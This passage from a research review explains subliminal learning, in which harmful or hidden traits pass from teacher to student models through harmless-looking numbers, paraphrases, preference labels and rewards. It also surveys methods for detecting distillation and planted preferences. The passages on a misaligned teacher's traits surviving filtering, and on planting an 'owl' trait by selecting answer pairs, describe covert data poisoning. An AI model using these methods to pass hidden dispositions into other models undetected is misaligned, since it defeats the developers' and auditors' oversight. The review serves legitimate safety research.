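In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which introduced the term, Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded every answer that broke a strict number format, then used SFT to train a student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. When teacher and student were both GPT-4.1, the student named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favorite. These figures come from Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data*, about the version published in *Nature* in April 2026.

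A more worrying experiment used a misaligned teacher, meaning one that gives harmful answers to ordinary questions. Its students became misaligned too when they trained on its number lists, even after numbers with bad associations, such as 666, were removed. The same happened when students trained on its reasoning about mathematics problems, although Cloud and colleagues kept only correct, harmless-looking solutions. They read many of the training examples and asked language models to classify them, but neither method reliably revealed the trait.

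They also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student for one small enough step on any of the teacher's outputs moves it toward the teacher, whatever the questions are about.

A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows why. Suppose its preference for owls is 2u and its preference for the number 7 is u + v. The teacher is a copy with u raised by 0.1, which raises its preference for owls by 0.2 and its preference for 7 by 0.1. The student starts with the original weights and trains only to match the teacher's preference for 7. Gradient descent adds 0.05 to each weight, which raises the student's preference for owls by 0.1, half the teacher's increase.

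Now suppose the student started from different weights, and its liking for 7 is v − u. Gradient descent then matches the teacher by lowering u by 0.05 and raising v by 0.05, which reduces the student's liking for owls. Without shared starting weights, we can't infer from a change in one habit how the other will change. Even with them, the theorem covers only a tiny step and doesn't predict how strong the trait will become.

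The language models mostly behaved as the theorem suggests. A GPT-4.1 nano student trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher picked up the teacher's favorite animal, but a Qwen2.5 student did not. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. If traits passed only between models that share a checkpoint, most developers would have little reason to worry, because their reference answers usually come from a different model than the one they are training.

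### What carries the trait

One explanation is that a few tokens in the text carry the signal. Suppose two teachers, one that loves owls and one that loves cats, continue the same list of numbers. They agree on most of the next tokens, but at some point one would write 384 and the other 391. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to these tokens, which they called divergence tokens. When they left them out of the training loss, most of the effect disappeared.

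In some models, much of the transfer doesn't depend on the order of the numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher started its lists with each number, then built random lists with the same frequencies. Small Pythia students trained on these lists still showed 40–92% of the usual transfer, but OLMo students showed only 5–36%.

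Blank and colleagues measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifted the teacher's average internal activations. This shift is a steering vector, like the refusal direction that König and colleagues subtracted. The teacher's number lists passed on the trait when the vector was added without the instruction, but passed on almost none of it when the instruction was kept and the vector removed. Training shifted the student's activations in a similar way, and reversing that shift removed more than half of the student's new preference.

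This account also predicts which traits will transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested on Qwen (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector didn't change the model's favorite animal, and the students didn't learn to prefer those animals either. The account may also explain why Mansurov and colleagues' trigger-word refusals didn't pass through ordinary answers, since a rule that is rarely active probably shifts the teacher's average activations very little.

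Students may also pick up a trait related to the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that training on numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75% of the paper's 900 tests, but chance alone would give 97%, because each test had 30 candidate traits. The stronger evidence is that traits related to the teacher's gained more than unrelated ones in all 30 experimental conditions. A test for only the author's exact disposition could therefore miss part of the author's influence.

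### How fragile is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depended on LoRA, a training method that uses less compute than full training. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. With Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Both preferences transferred less well at higher ranks, and neither transferred when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

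The instructions at the start of a conversation mattered even more. One student was trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, under an instruction that called the student ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals, compared with only 0.9% under Qwen's default instruction. A developer who tested it only with the default instruction would have concluded that nothing had transferred.

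Tang and colleagues dispute that LoRA is necessary, because they got transfer in a small Pythia model while training all its weights. They also got it with plain gradient descent, which contradicts Blank and colleagues' finding that the effect needs a more sophisticated optimizer, and between models that don't share a starting point. The table shows how many students developed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student had, and how much those students' probability of naming it rose.

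| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

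A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes a big difference. These models are small, with 160 million to about a billion parameters, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training so long that it damaged the student's language skills.

On-policy distillation transferred preferences between different models more easily. A preference for bears passed between models in 26 of 30 pairs, although the students wrote all the text and Tang and colleagues screened it for references to bears. But when a teacher scores every possible next token, its scores include the probability it assigns to the word "bear". In a version that used only the teacher's ten likeliest tokens, transfer dropped sharply once the researchers excluded animal names from the scores, so part of the transfer came from explicit scores for those names.

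### From numbers to sentences

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested a case closer to real reference answers than lists of random numbers. They gave the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, a favorite animal and fixed what it had to express by having it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated topics, such as microscopes. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words related to the animal.

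SFT on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases made another copy of GPT-4.1 nano choose dolphins 19.1 points more often than SFT on a neutral teacher's paraphrases did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased hostile claims such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies", its student still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. A developer therefore can't expect to cancel an author's leaning just by having it restate the other side's arguments.

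The teacher doesn't even have to write the text. Aden-Ali and colleagues developed a way to plant a trait by choosing among existing pairs of answers, which *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes and tests. It gives each pair the score

w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

Here x is the question, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one and s a hidden instruction such as "You love owls". Suppose the log-probabilities of the two answers are −20 and −25 with the instruction and −21 and −24 without it. The gap between them is 5 with the instruction and 3 without it, so the score w is 5 − 3 = 2. The score is positive because the instruction raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The method keeps the pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores and trains a student on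 them with DPO.

The theory behind it, called log-linearity, treats an instruction as a roughly constant push on the log-probabilities of all answers. Each selected pair pushes the student slightly in that direction, and many pairs together have an effect similar to the instruction's. Unlike the owl numbers, the selected pairs also affect students built on other models. Developers who let a model choose the preferred answers, as the *Tulu 3* team did with GPT-4o, could pass on that model's leanings in this way.

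### Correct science answers from a harm-accepting teacher

*Imprinting* tests a more serious disposition under conditions close to ordinary distillation. Its two main teachers are versions of Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on the same 22 sentence openings but with opposite endings. One opening is "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding teacher learned to delay the change until the risk is gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat 2% as low enough to proceed.

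The main test, ManagerBench, has a model make decisions for an organization. In one scenario, faster delivery routes would halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance, the share of such scenarios in which the model chooses the safe option, was 24.9% for the harm-accepting teacher and 56.3% for the harm-avoiding one. Their scores on knowledge and reasoning hardly differed.

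Both teachers and the original Qwen3-32B then answered the same questions, mostly about science, with step-by-step reasoning. The training data included only the about 6,900 questions that all three answered correctly. Three smaller models showed the following harm avoidance after SFT on each teacher's answers.

| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Transfer |
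|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 0.88 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% | 0.48 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 0.75 |

The last column is the difference between the two students divided by the 31.4-point difference between their teachers. Transfer was substantial for all three students, although none is a copy of the teacher and two come from other companies.

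The table also shows why the comparison needs matched authors. Ministral and Granite became more harm-avoiding after training on the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but the original teacher's answers raised harm avoidance much more. Comparing the trained models only with the untrained ones would show the first increase, but not that the harm-accepting teacher had made it smaller.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Imprinting* repeated the Qwen and Granite training twice with other random seeds. The gap between the two Qwen students was 27.7 points in the first run and 18.7 and 23.2 in the repeats. The gap between the Granite students was 23.5 points in the first run and 18.6 and 16.7 in the repeats. The table uses the first run, which gave the largest gap for both.

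Some of the students' extra harm avoidance was probably a general reluctance to take risks rather than concern for people. ManagerBench includes scenarios in which only property is at risk and the sensible choice is to go ahead. Qwen went ahead in 95.3% of these after training on the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but in only 85.4% after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's.

Teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B had a weaker influence. Their harm avoidance differed by 26.8 points, but their students' differed by only 13.6 points for Qwen (a transfer of 0.51), 6.0 for Ministral (0.22) and 0.3 for Granite (0.01). Ministral comes from the same company as the Mistral teachers but picked up less from them than Qwen did, so being in the same model family doesn't explain the pattern. *Imprinting* doesn't identify the cause.

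The teachers' dispositions had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 20.5% of HarmBench requests after training on the harm-accepting Qwen teacher's answers and 22.0% after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's. But the teachers' own compliance rates were 5.5% and 5.0%, so they had almost no difference to pass on. This result doesn't conflict with the transfer König and colleagues found with teachers that refused at very different rates.

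### Which words carried the disposition

*Imprinting* also looked for divergence tokens in the science answers. At each position, both teachers predicted the next token from the same preceding text. A position counted if the teacher that wrote the answer predicted the token that appears there and the other teacher predicted a different one. Only about 2% of positions counted, far fewer than in number lists, probably because a correct solution leaves less room for choice.

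New students then trained without a loss on those positions, and other students trained without a loss on the same number of randomly chosen positions.

| Positions left out | Harm-avoidance gap, Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-avoidance gap, Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Random | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

Granite's result is clear, because 9.5 points is well below the smallest gap in any of its ordinary runs. Qwen's gap of 19.6 points is within the range of its ordinary runs, 18.7 to 27.7, so it could be due to chance. Part of the effect remained even for Granite, so the disposition must also show in tokens that both teachers would have chosen, or in a less obvious pattern. The effect also persisted when another model rewrote the answers, and after later safety training.

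Most divergence tokens are ordinary words and symbols, such as "the" or a dollar sign in a formula. But the words on which the teachers differed most include "spread", "round" and "highlights" for the harm-accepting teacher, and "hold", "outcome" and "alone" for the harm-avoiding teacher. These words, or close variants, also appear in the endings that each teacher learned, such as "round the risk down" and "hold the change". The teachers seem to have carried some vocabulary from their training about harm into their science answers.

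This could help explain how the disposition reached models from other families. If those models also associate "hold" with caution, the signal is partly the word's ordinary meaning, though too faint for a reader to notice. Real authors may reveal their dispositions in the same way, because a cautious writer's favorite words can appear even in an explanation of photosynthesis. But 22 repeated sentences may affect vocabulary more than a disposition that developed gradually, so these results could overstate what ordinary authors pass on.

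### Political leanings in mathematics answers

Liu and colleagues, who trained models on mixtures of two groups' survey answers, used some of those models as teachers. For each pair of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, they picked one Llama-3.1-8B model that leaned toward each side. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). SFT on these answers produced pairs of students, which then took the survey. The preference gap is

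gap = Agr(S⁺) − Agr(S⁻)

where Agr is the share of a student's matching answers that agree with group 1, as before. S⁺ is the student of the teacher that leaned toward group 1, and S⁻ is the student of the other teacher. If the first student agreed with Democrats 56% of the time and the second 48%, the gap would be 0.08.

The gap was positive for every benchmark, every pair of groups and all three students, two of which came from other model families. It was also positive on survey questions that were not used to train the teachers. Teachers trained with SFT and then GRPO produced the largest gaps, and those trained with SFT and then DPO produced the smallest, even though Liu and colleagues had chosen teachers with similar leanings.

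The students may not have absorbed political views, though. These teachers had partly learned to prefer certain option numbers rather than certain opinions. WinoGrande answers are option numbers, so they could pass on that preference directly. The mathematics answers are free text, which makes this harder, but they are full of digits, and the students still had to answer the survey with an option number. A survey answered in sentences would better test whether political opinions had transferred.

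### Could a reward carry the signal?

*Imprinting* also tried on-policy distillation on the science questions, with one of the Qwen teachers scoring the student's own answers. Over three runs, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance averaged 28.4% with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. Granite's averages were 33.4% and 42.5%. The transfer was about 0.24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.29 for Granite, well below the SFT figures, though the training settings also differed.

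On-policy distillation gives each token its own score, while a reference-based reward usually gives one number for the whole answer. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and the teacher's disposition makes it score each one slightly higher or lower than a neutral model would. On-policy distillation applies each difference to its own token. A per-answer reward built from the same differences is their sum, and basic GRPO applies that sum to every token.

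If the differences are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the other 199 add noise with a standard deviation of √199, or about 14, to any one token's score. The student would have to see that token in about 200 answers before averaging reduced the noise to 1. The signal can still be found, but it takes far more data. Even SFT on number lists, which trains on every token, has usually needed tens of thousands of examples, as *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes.

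A total can also reward something unrelated to the disposition. *Imprinting* first tried on-policy distillation with a method that credits earlier tokens with the scores of later ones. Most tokens had slightly negative scores, so shorter answers got higher totals. Within 125 steps, the average answer shrank from 449 tokens to 6.

Still, even one bit per comparison can be enough to pass on a preference. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral Qwen2.5-7B wrote five number lists for each prompt. Another copy judged them, and the preferred answer was the list whose probability rose most when the judge was told to love cats. DPO on these choices raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points compared with a control, and DPO on the reversed choices lowered it by 7.9. The signal is unusually clean here, because subtracting the neutral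 judge's score leaves only the effect of the instruction.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) filtered nothing out. They used GRPO to train student models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, which wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables in groups of eight lists. The reward for each list was its log-probability under a judge model that had a favorite animal. The judge was usually a copy of the student's starting model. They trained a matching student with a judge that preferred a different animal.

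The students' preferences moved toward their own judges' animals in 18 of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, although one of the 18 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The transfer disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges disagreed, which made up a few percent of the reward's variance.

The effects were small. In the 18 successful cases, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed between the paired students by about 2–18%. The animals that students named changed in only two of the twelve cases checked, which could be chance given the number of tests. Judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers over polite, gentle or neutral ones also influenced students that wrote only nonsense. By the end of training, students had moved toward the judge's preference in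 four of twelve such cases and away from it in two.

Transfer depended on which model was the judge. Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from a different model family or was a larger model. Those judges' scores reflected their preferences, but the lists they favored didn't shift the student's preference.

This is close to a direct test of a reference-based reward, but the judge scored the student's text without comparing it to a reference. With a reference, the outcome should depend on how the reward is calculated. If both *Imprinting* teachers answered a multiple-choice science question correctly, a reward that checks only the final option gives the same score whichever teacher wrote the reference, so it can't pass on their attitudes to harm. A rubric about the science would remove nearly all of the difference between the teachers, and an embedding would probably remove most of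 it.

BLEU would preserve some of the influence of the author's word choices. In a 150-word reference, 2% is three words. If a student's answer otherwise matches the reference, changing one word in the middle lowers full BLEU by about 1.7%. GRPO would magnify such small differences, but they would add up only if the author's vocabulary pushed in the same direction on most questions. VeriFree's references are too short to reveal much about their author.

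Two changes would make Chang and colleagues' matched-author experiment a direct test of whether a disposition can pass through the BLEU reward. The harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would write the references, and the students would take ManagerBench afterwards.

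## What does a trained model reveal about the author of its references?

In the experiments so far, researchers knew who the author was. An outsider usually has only the finished model, because few developers publish their training data. The next section covers methods that need the data and can trace a habit to particular answers. Without the data, an investigator can still try to name the author or look for dispositions that training added. Most of the research is about naming the author, partly because AI companies want to know whether rivals train on their models' answers.

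### Choosing among candidate authors

The usual approach starts with a list of candidate authors. The investigator gives the same questions to the trained model and to every candidate, measures some feature of the answers, and picks the candidate that the trained model most resembles. The hard part is finding a feature that distinguishes the candidates.

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried several ways to identify the author from the trained model. They used SFT to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on answers by one of five candidates: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral or Gemma2-9B. The tasks were summarizing texts, answering questions with written-out reasoning, and following general instructions. Guessing the author at random would be right 20% of the time.

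Overall similarity in wording was almost useless for identifying a student's teacher. On OpenbookQA, the student of Llama3-8B had a similarity of 0.54 with its real teacher and 0.56 with Llama3-70B, probably because answers to the same question share much of their vocabulary. Picking the candidate that assigned the highest probability to the student's text was also unreliable.

Grammar was more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues labelled each word with its part of speech and found the 50 most common sequences of four labels. "A steep rise in" and "the old bridge over", for example, both consist of a determiner, an adjective, a noun and a preposition. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize each teacher by these patterns and then applied it to the students' texts. The table compares this classifier with one that used runs of one to four words.

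| Dataset | Accuracy with runs of words | Accuracy with grammar patterns |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| PubMed (summaries of scientific papers) | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (summaries of film reviews) | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| QuaRel (questions about cause and effect) | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.56 | 0.55 |

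The paper's text gives different figures for three of the datasets, but in both versions grammar does best on every dataset except Alpaca. Particular words were also informative once a classifier had learned which ones to look for. Wadhwa and colleagues say that the practical value of these accuracies is unclear. If the accuracies are for single texts, as the setup suggests, combining many texts from one student should identify its teacher more reliably, unless the classifier keeps confusing the same two teachers.

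Stock phrases are tempting clues, but "Certainly!" became common in Qwen models whose references hardly contained it.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A model can resemble a candidate for reasons unrelated to its references, such as similar pretraining data. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, therefore measure what changed during training. The "reference" in their title is an earlier version of the suspect model, not a reference answer. Their method has four steps:

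1. Collect public questions, which can differ from the ones used in training.
2. Have each candidate author answer them.
3. Compute the average loss per token of each answer under the suspect model and under its earlier version.
4. Subtract the suspect model's loss from the earlier version's, and average the result for each candidate.

The candidate with the highest average score is the likeliest author. Here is an invented example with two candidates.

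| Candidate | Loss under earlier version | Loss under suspect model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The suspect model has a lower loss on author A's answers than on author B's, perhaps only because A writes plain prose that any model would predict well. But training lowered the loss on B's answers far more, which suggests that B wrote the references.

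Rawat and colleagues first tried this on 19 small students that they had trained with SFT, using four candidate teachers. The score identified the right teacher for all 19, while the suspect model's loss alone identified it for only 2. In one test, the right teacher already ranked first after the student had trained on 32 answers.

They then tested seven released models, treating the training questions and settings as unknown. Six were DeepSeek's distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and the seventh was s1.1-32B, which other developers had trained on R1's answers. R1 ranked first among ten candidate teachers for all seven models.

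To rule out chance, Rawat and colleagues counted the questions on which R1 had the highest score. If the ranking were random, R1 would win each question with a probability of 1/10, or about 20 questions out of 200. The probability of at least w wins would be

P(wins ≥ w) = Σ C(200, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = w to 200

The reported probabilities range from 10⁻²⁰⁰ (200 wins out of 200) to about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸ (171 wins out of 200). These rule out a random ranking, but the author could still be one that writes like R1 and isn't on the list.

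The result depended on seeing R1's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues scored only R1's final answers, accuracy fell to 0%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The students had learned from R1's long reasoning, so training probably made any model's long reasoning more predictable to them, which would favor other candidates whose reasoning was still visible. The method doesn't always need visible reasoning, because it also identified Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't write separate reasoning, as the teacher of all seven of its students. But many commercial models hide their reasoning, so the method may fail for the authors that companies most want to check.

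The method was also less accurate when the teacher had unusual instructions. When Llama-3.3-70B had written its answers under a highly customized prompt, the method identified it as the teacher for only two of four students. Showing the candidates a few of the student's answers beforehand raised that to three.

### When the author is not on the list

Picking the highest score always produces a name, even if none of the candidates wrote the references. Rawat and colleagues therefore also look at the margin δ between the two highest average scores. A real author should win clearly. They compare the margin with a threshold τ, learned from models whose teachers are known:

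t = (δ − τ) / (s / √N)

Here N is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the top two candidates. Suppose δ is 0.20, τ is 0.10, s is 0.5 and N is 200. Then t is 2.83, and the probability of a value at least that large is about 0.0026 if the true margin is no larger than τ. Because the winner is the best of ten candidates, they multiply this probability by nine, which gives 0.023. They call a model distilled only if the result is below 0.05 on two separate sets of questions and the top candidate is the same teacher in both.

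With R1 on the list, this stricter test detected six of the seven released models and missed s1.1-32B. With R1 removed, it flagged none of the other candidates. But the threshold for each model was set using the other six, which had the same teacher. In the experiments with 19 students, Rawat and colleagues also set the threshold without using any students of the same teacher. When they removed that teacher from the list, the test wrongly flagged another candidate in 5 of 19 cases. The strength of the signal varies a lot between teachers, so a threshold that suits one can be far off for another.

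Authors that have learned from one another are harder to tell apart. Rawat and colleagues found signs that Alibaba's QwQ-32B had trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1, and that R1 had learned from OpenAI's o1 or from an earlier QwQ model. If so, a model trained on QwQ-32B's answers could look like one trained on R1's. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and one of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of copying its models.

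Part of the evidence about R1 comes from o1's habit of using unusual characters. Rawat and colleagues replaced those characters in o1's answers with plain-text codes and measured how much this raised the loss. The increase was 0.06 to 0.07 for four students they had trained on o1's answers. For R1 it was 0.94, over ten times as much, so something besides o1's influence may be involved. The size of the increase also seems to depend on which model is used as the earlier version. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the increase was 0.83 with the much older GPT-2 XL as the earlier version, but 0.32 with a smaller GPT-OSS model.

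All these tests assume one author and SFT as the last stage of training. They don't cover a pool like the *Tulu 3* collection, or answers that one model wrote and another rephrased. Nobody has tried them on human authors, although the scoring would work the same way if a person answered the questions. They are also untested on models trained with a reference-based reward. BLEU might leave a similar trace, because it rewards repeating the author's word sequences, but a reward that checks only a short final answer would probably leave very little.

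### Which sentences came from the author?

Even if an investigator knows who wrote the references, the model may have had a given habit before it was trained on them. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) try to separate habits learned from the teacher from those the student already had, sentence by sentence. They let the distilled model answer new questions, then feed each answer to the teacher, the original student and the distilled model. For each model, they compute a sentence's probability as the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

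Suppose a sentence has three tokens, to which the teacher gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The sentence's probability is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6)^(1/3) = 0.76. If the original student gives the first token only 0.3 and agrees on the rest, its figure is 0.52. Call the three models' figures T for the teacher, S for the original student and D for the distilled model. These rules apply in order:

- If no two of the three figures differ by more than α, the sentence is shared.
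- If T − S is greater than β, it comes from the teacher.
- If S − T is greater than β, it comes from the student.
- Otherwise, it is boosted, meaning that both models might have written it and distillation changed its probability, usually upward.

The sentence above is the second row of this invented example, which uses α = 0.1 and β = 0.15.

| Sentence | T | S | D | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
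| "So 3x equals 12." | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 | shared |
| "Wait, that's wrong." | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.80 | teacher |
| "The answer is C." | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.72 | student |
| "Let's try another way." | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.75 | boosted |

Liu and colleagues applied this to three released models that had learned to reason through SFT on text from larger models. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the answers on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, where the models analyzed the question and planned their approach. The boosted category is useful for studying dispositions because it separates habits that training strengthened from habits that came mainly from the author.

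A "teacher" label doesn't prove that a sentence came from that particular teacher. One of the three models had started from a student that handles only about 4,000 tokens well. Beyond that length, nearly all its sentences were labelled "teacher", but any model that handles long texts well would have given them a higher probability than the original student did. Liu and colleagues checked the method by analysing a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers with GPT-OSS-120B in place of its real teacher. The share of teacher sentences fell and the share of student sentences rose, so the method can help choose between candidate teachers. They tested it on mathematics and science, not on opinions or refusals.

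### Looking for the value itself

An investigator can identify the author of a model's references and still know little about which of the author's values the model adopted. Rawat and colleagues traced all six of DeepSeek's distilled models to R1 using a score, but Naseh and colleagues had found that the same models censored almost none of the prompts that R1 censored. An investigator who assumed that the models shared R1's political behavior would have been wrong.

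In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) look for a hidden preference without trying to identify its source. They planted a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta in Llama-3.2-3B. As in the subliminal learning experiments, the teacher was instructed to favor owls or Fanta, and the student trained on number sequences, in this case by on-policy distillation. They stopped training once the student showed the preference when asked about animals or soft drinks, but almost never on other topics.

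The investigator doesn't know the topic, so they would ask the right question only by luck. Talaei and colleagues make the preference easier to find by copying the difference between the suspect model and its base model into a very small add-on called a cartridge. It works like 16 tokens of invisible text placed before every prompt. They freeze the base model and train only the cartridge, until the base model with the cartridge matches the suspect model's probabilities on 5,000 ordinary instructions.

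The cartridge is too small to reproduce every difference, so training favors the ones that recur across many prompts. Suppose the planted preference raises the log-probability of "owl" by 0.30 on every prompt, while many scattered side effects of training lower it by 0.25 on unrelated topics. The net effect on those topics is 0.05, too small to notice. If the cartridge keeps the consistent 0.30 but only 0.05 of the scattered reduction, the net effect becomes 0.25, five times as large.

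Measurements on the owl model fit this account. When Talaei and colleagues split the difference between the two models into components, the eight strongest contained 86% of the push toward owls but only 51% of the total change.

They then had an auditing program called Petri, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, question each model in 30 sessions. The table shows how often it named the planted preference. For comparison, they copied the suspect model's behavior into a LoRA add-on and into a fully trained copy of the base model.

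| Model and preference | Suspect model | Cartridge | LoRA | Full copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, owls | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
| Llama, Fanta | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |
| Llama, owls, described but never named | 20% | 100% | 27% | 27% |
| Llama, Fanta, described but never named | 30% | 100% | 27% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B, owls | 12% | 40% | 7% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B, Fanta | 8% | 47% | 7% | 3% |

In the third and fourth rows, the teacher's instruction described the animal or drink without naming it. After the owl model went through another round of training, using GRPO on grade-school mathematics, Petri still identified the preference in 28 of 30 sessions with the cartridge.

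Petri found the Fanta preference in only 37% of sessions even with the smallest LoRA add-on, so size alone doesn't explain the cartridge's advantage. Talaei and colleagues think the rest comes from how they planted the preference. The teacher got it from an instruction, and a cartridge influences a model in much the same way as an instruction. A real author's caution or political slant usually has no such simple source, so the cartridge might capture it less well. Talaei and colleagues say a bias like political framing may be too spread out for the method, but they haven't tested it.

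Petri was also told that the model had a hidden preference, though not which one, and a real investigator might not know that. In about 25% of sessions, Petri reported a bias in favor of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. Talaei and colleagues could ignore such reports because they knew the right answer. They report no test of a cartridge made from a model without a planted preference, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

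The method also requires the base model and the suspect model's output probabilities, which companies often don't release. And because it compares the model before and after training, it would detect a habit like saying "Certainly!" as readily as one learned from the author.

### What evidence do AI companies offer?

When AI companies accuse others of training on their models' answers, they mostly rely on records of who sent the requests. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and other technical traces. It presented no tests of the companies' models.

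Some of the requests that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against rubrics, so that it served as a reward model. Claude's preferences could then reach a student model through the scores, even if the student never trained on Claude's text. Others asked for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions. If a student trained on those answers, Claude would be the author of its references, but the political slant would come from whoever wrote the requests.

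Anthropic also states that models distilled this way are unlikely to keep its safeguards, but it offers no measurements to support this claim about dispositions. The experiments on refusals make the claim plausible but suggest that the loss of safeguards depends on the student and on what the references contain.

OpenAI's case against Moonshot is similar. Downing (2026) reports in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that OpenAI logged 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI did not offer hard evidence that people associated with Moonshot were responsible. Two months earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs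 (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence for the US government's claims about Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

US security agencies went further in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies and stated that DeepSeek used such campaigns to train its R1 and V3 models. Its summary describes how the companies gained access and how much text they collected. China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected such accusations when it responded to the claims about Kimi K3, and argued that distillation is common in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

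Request records can show that someone collected a model's answers, but not that a particular model was trained on them. OpenAI could look for evidence of such training more easily than outsiders can, because it has the hidden reasoning. If it could obtain the token probabilities that Kimi K3 and an earlier Kimi model assign to that reasoning, it could check whether training had made the reasoning more predictable.

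## How can a disposition be traced to particular answers?

An investigator who has the training data can try to trace a habit to a training stage, a dataset or a single answer. Smaller parts are harder to identify, because one answer among hundreds of thousands changes the model very little. Most of the evidence comes from direct training on an author's text, through SFT or preference pairs. Only one of the studies below traced a habit to answers that a reward had reinforced.

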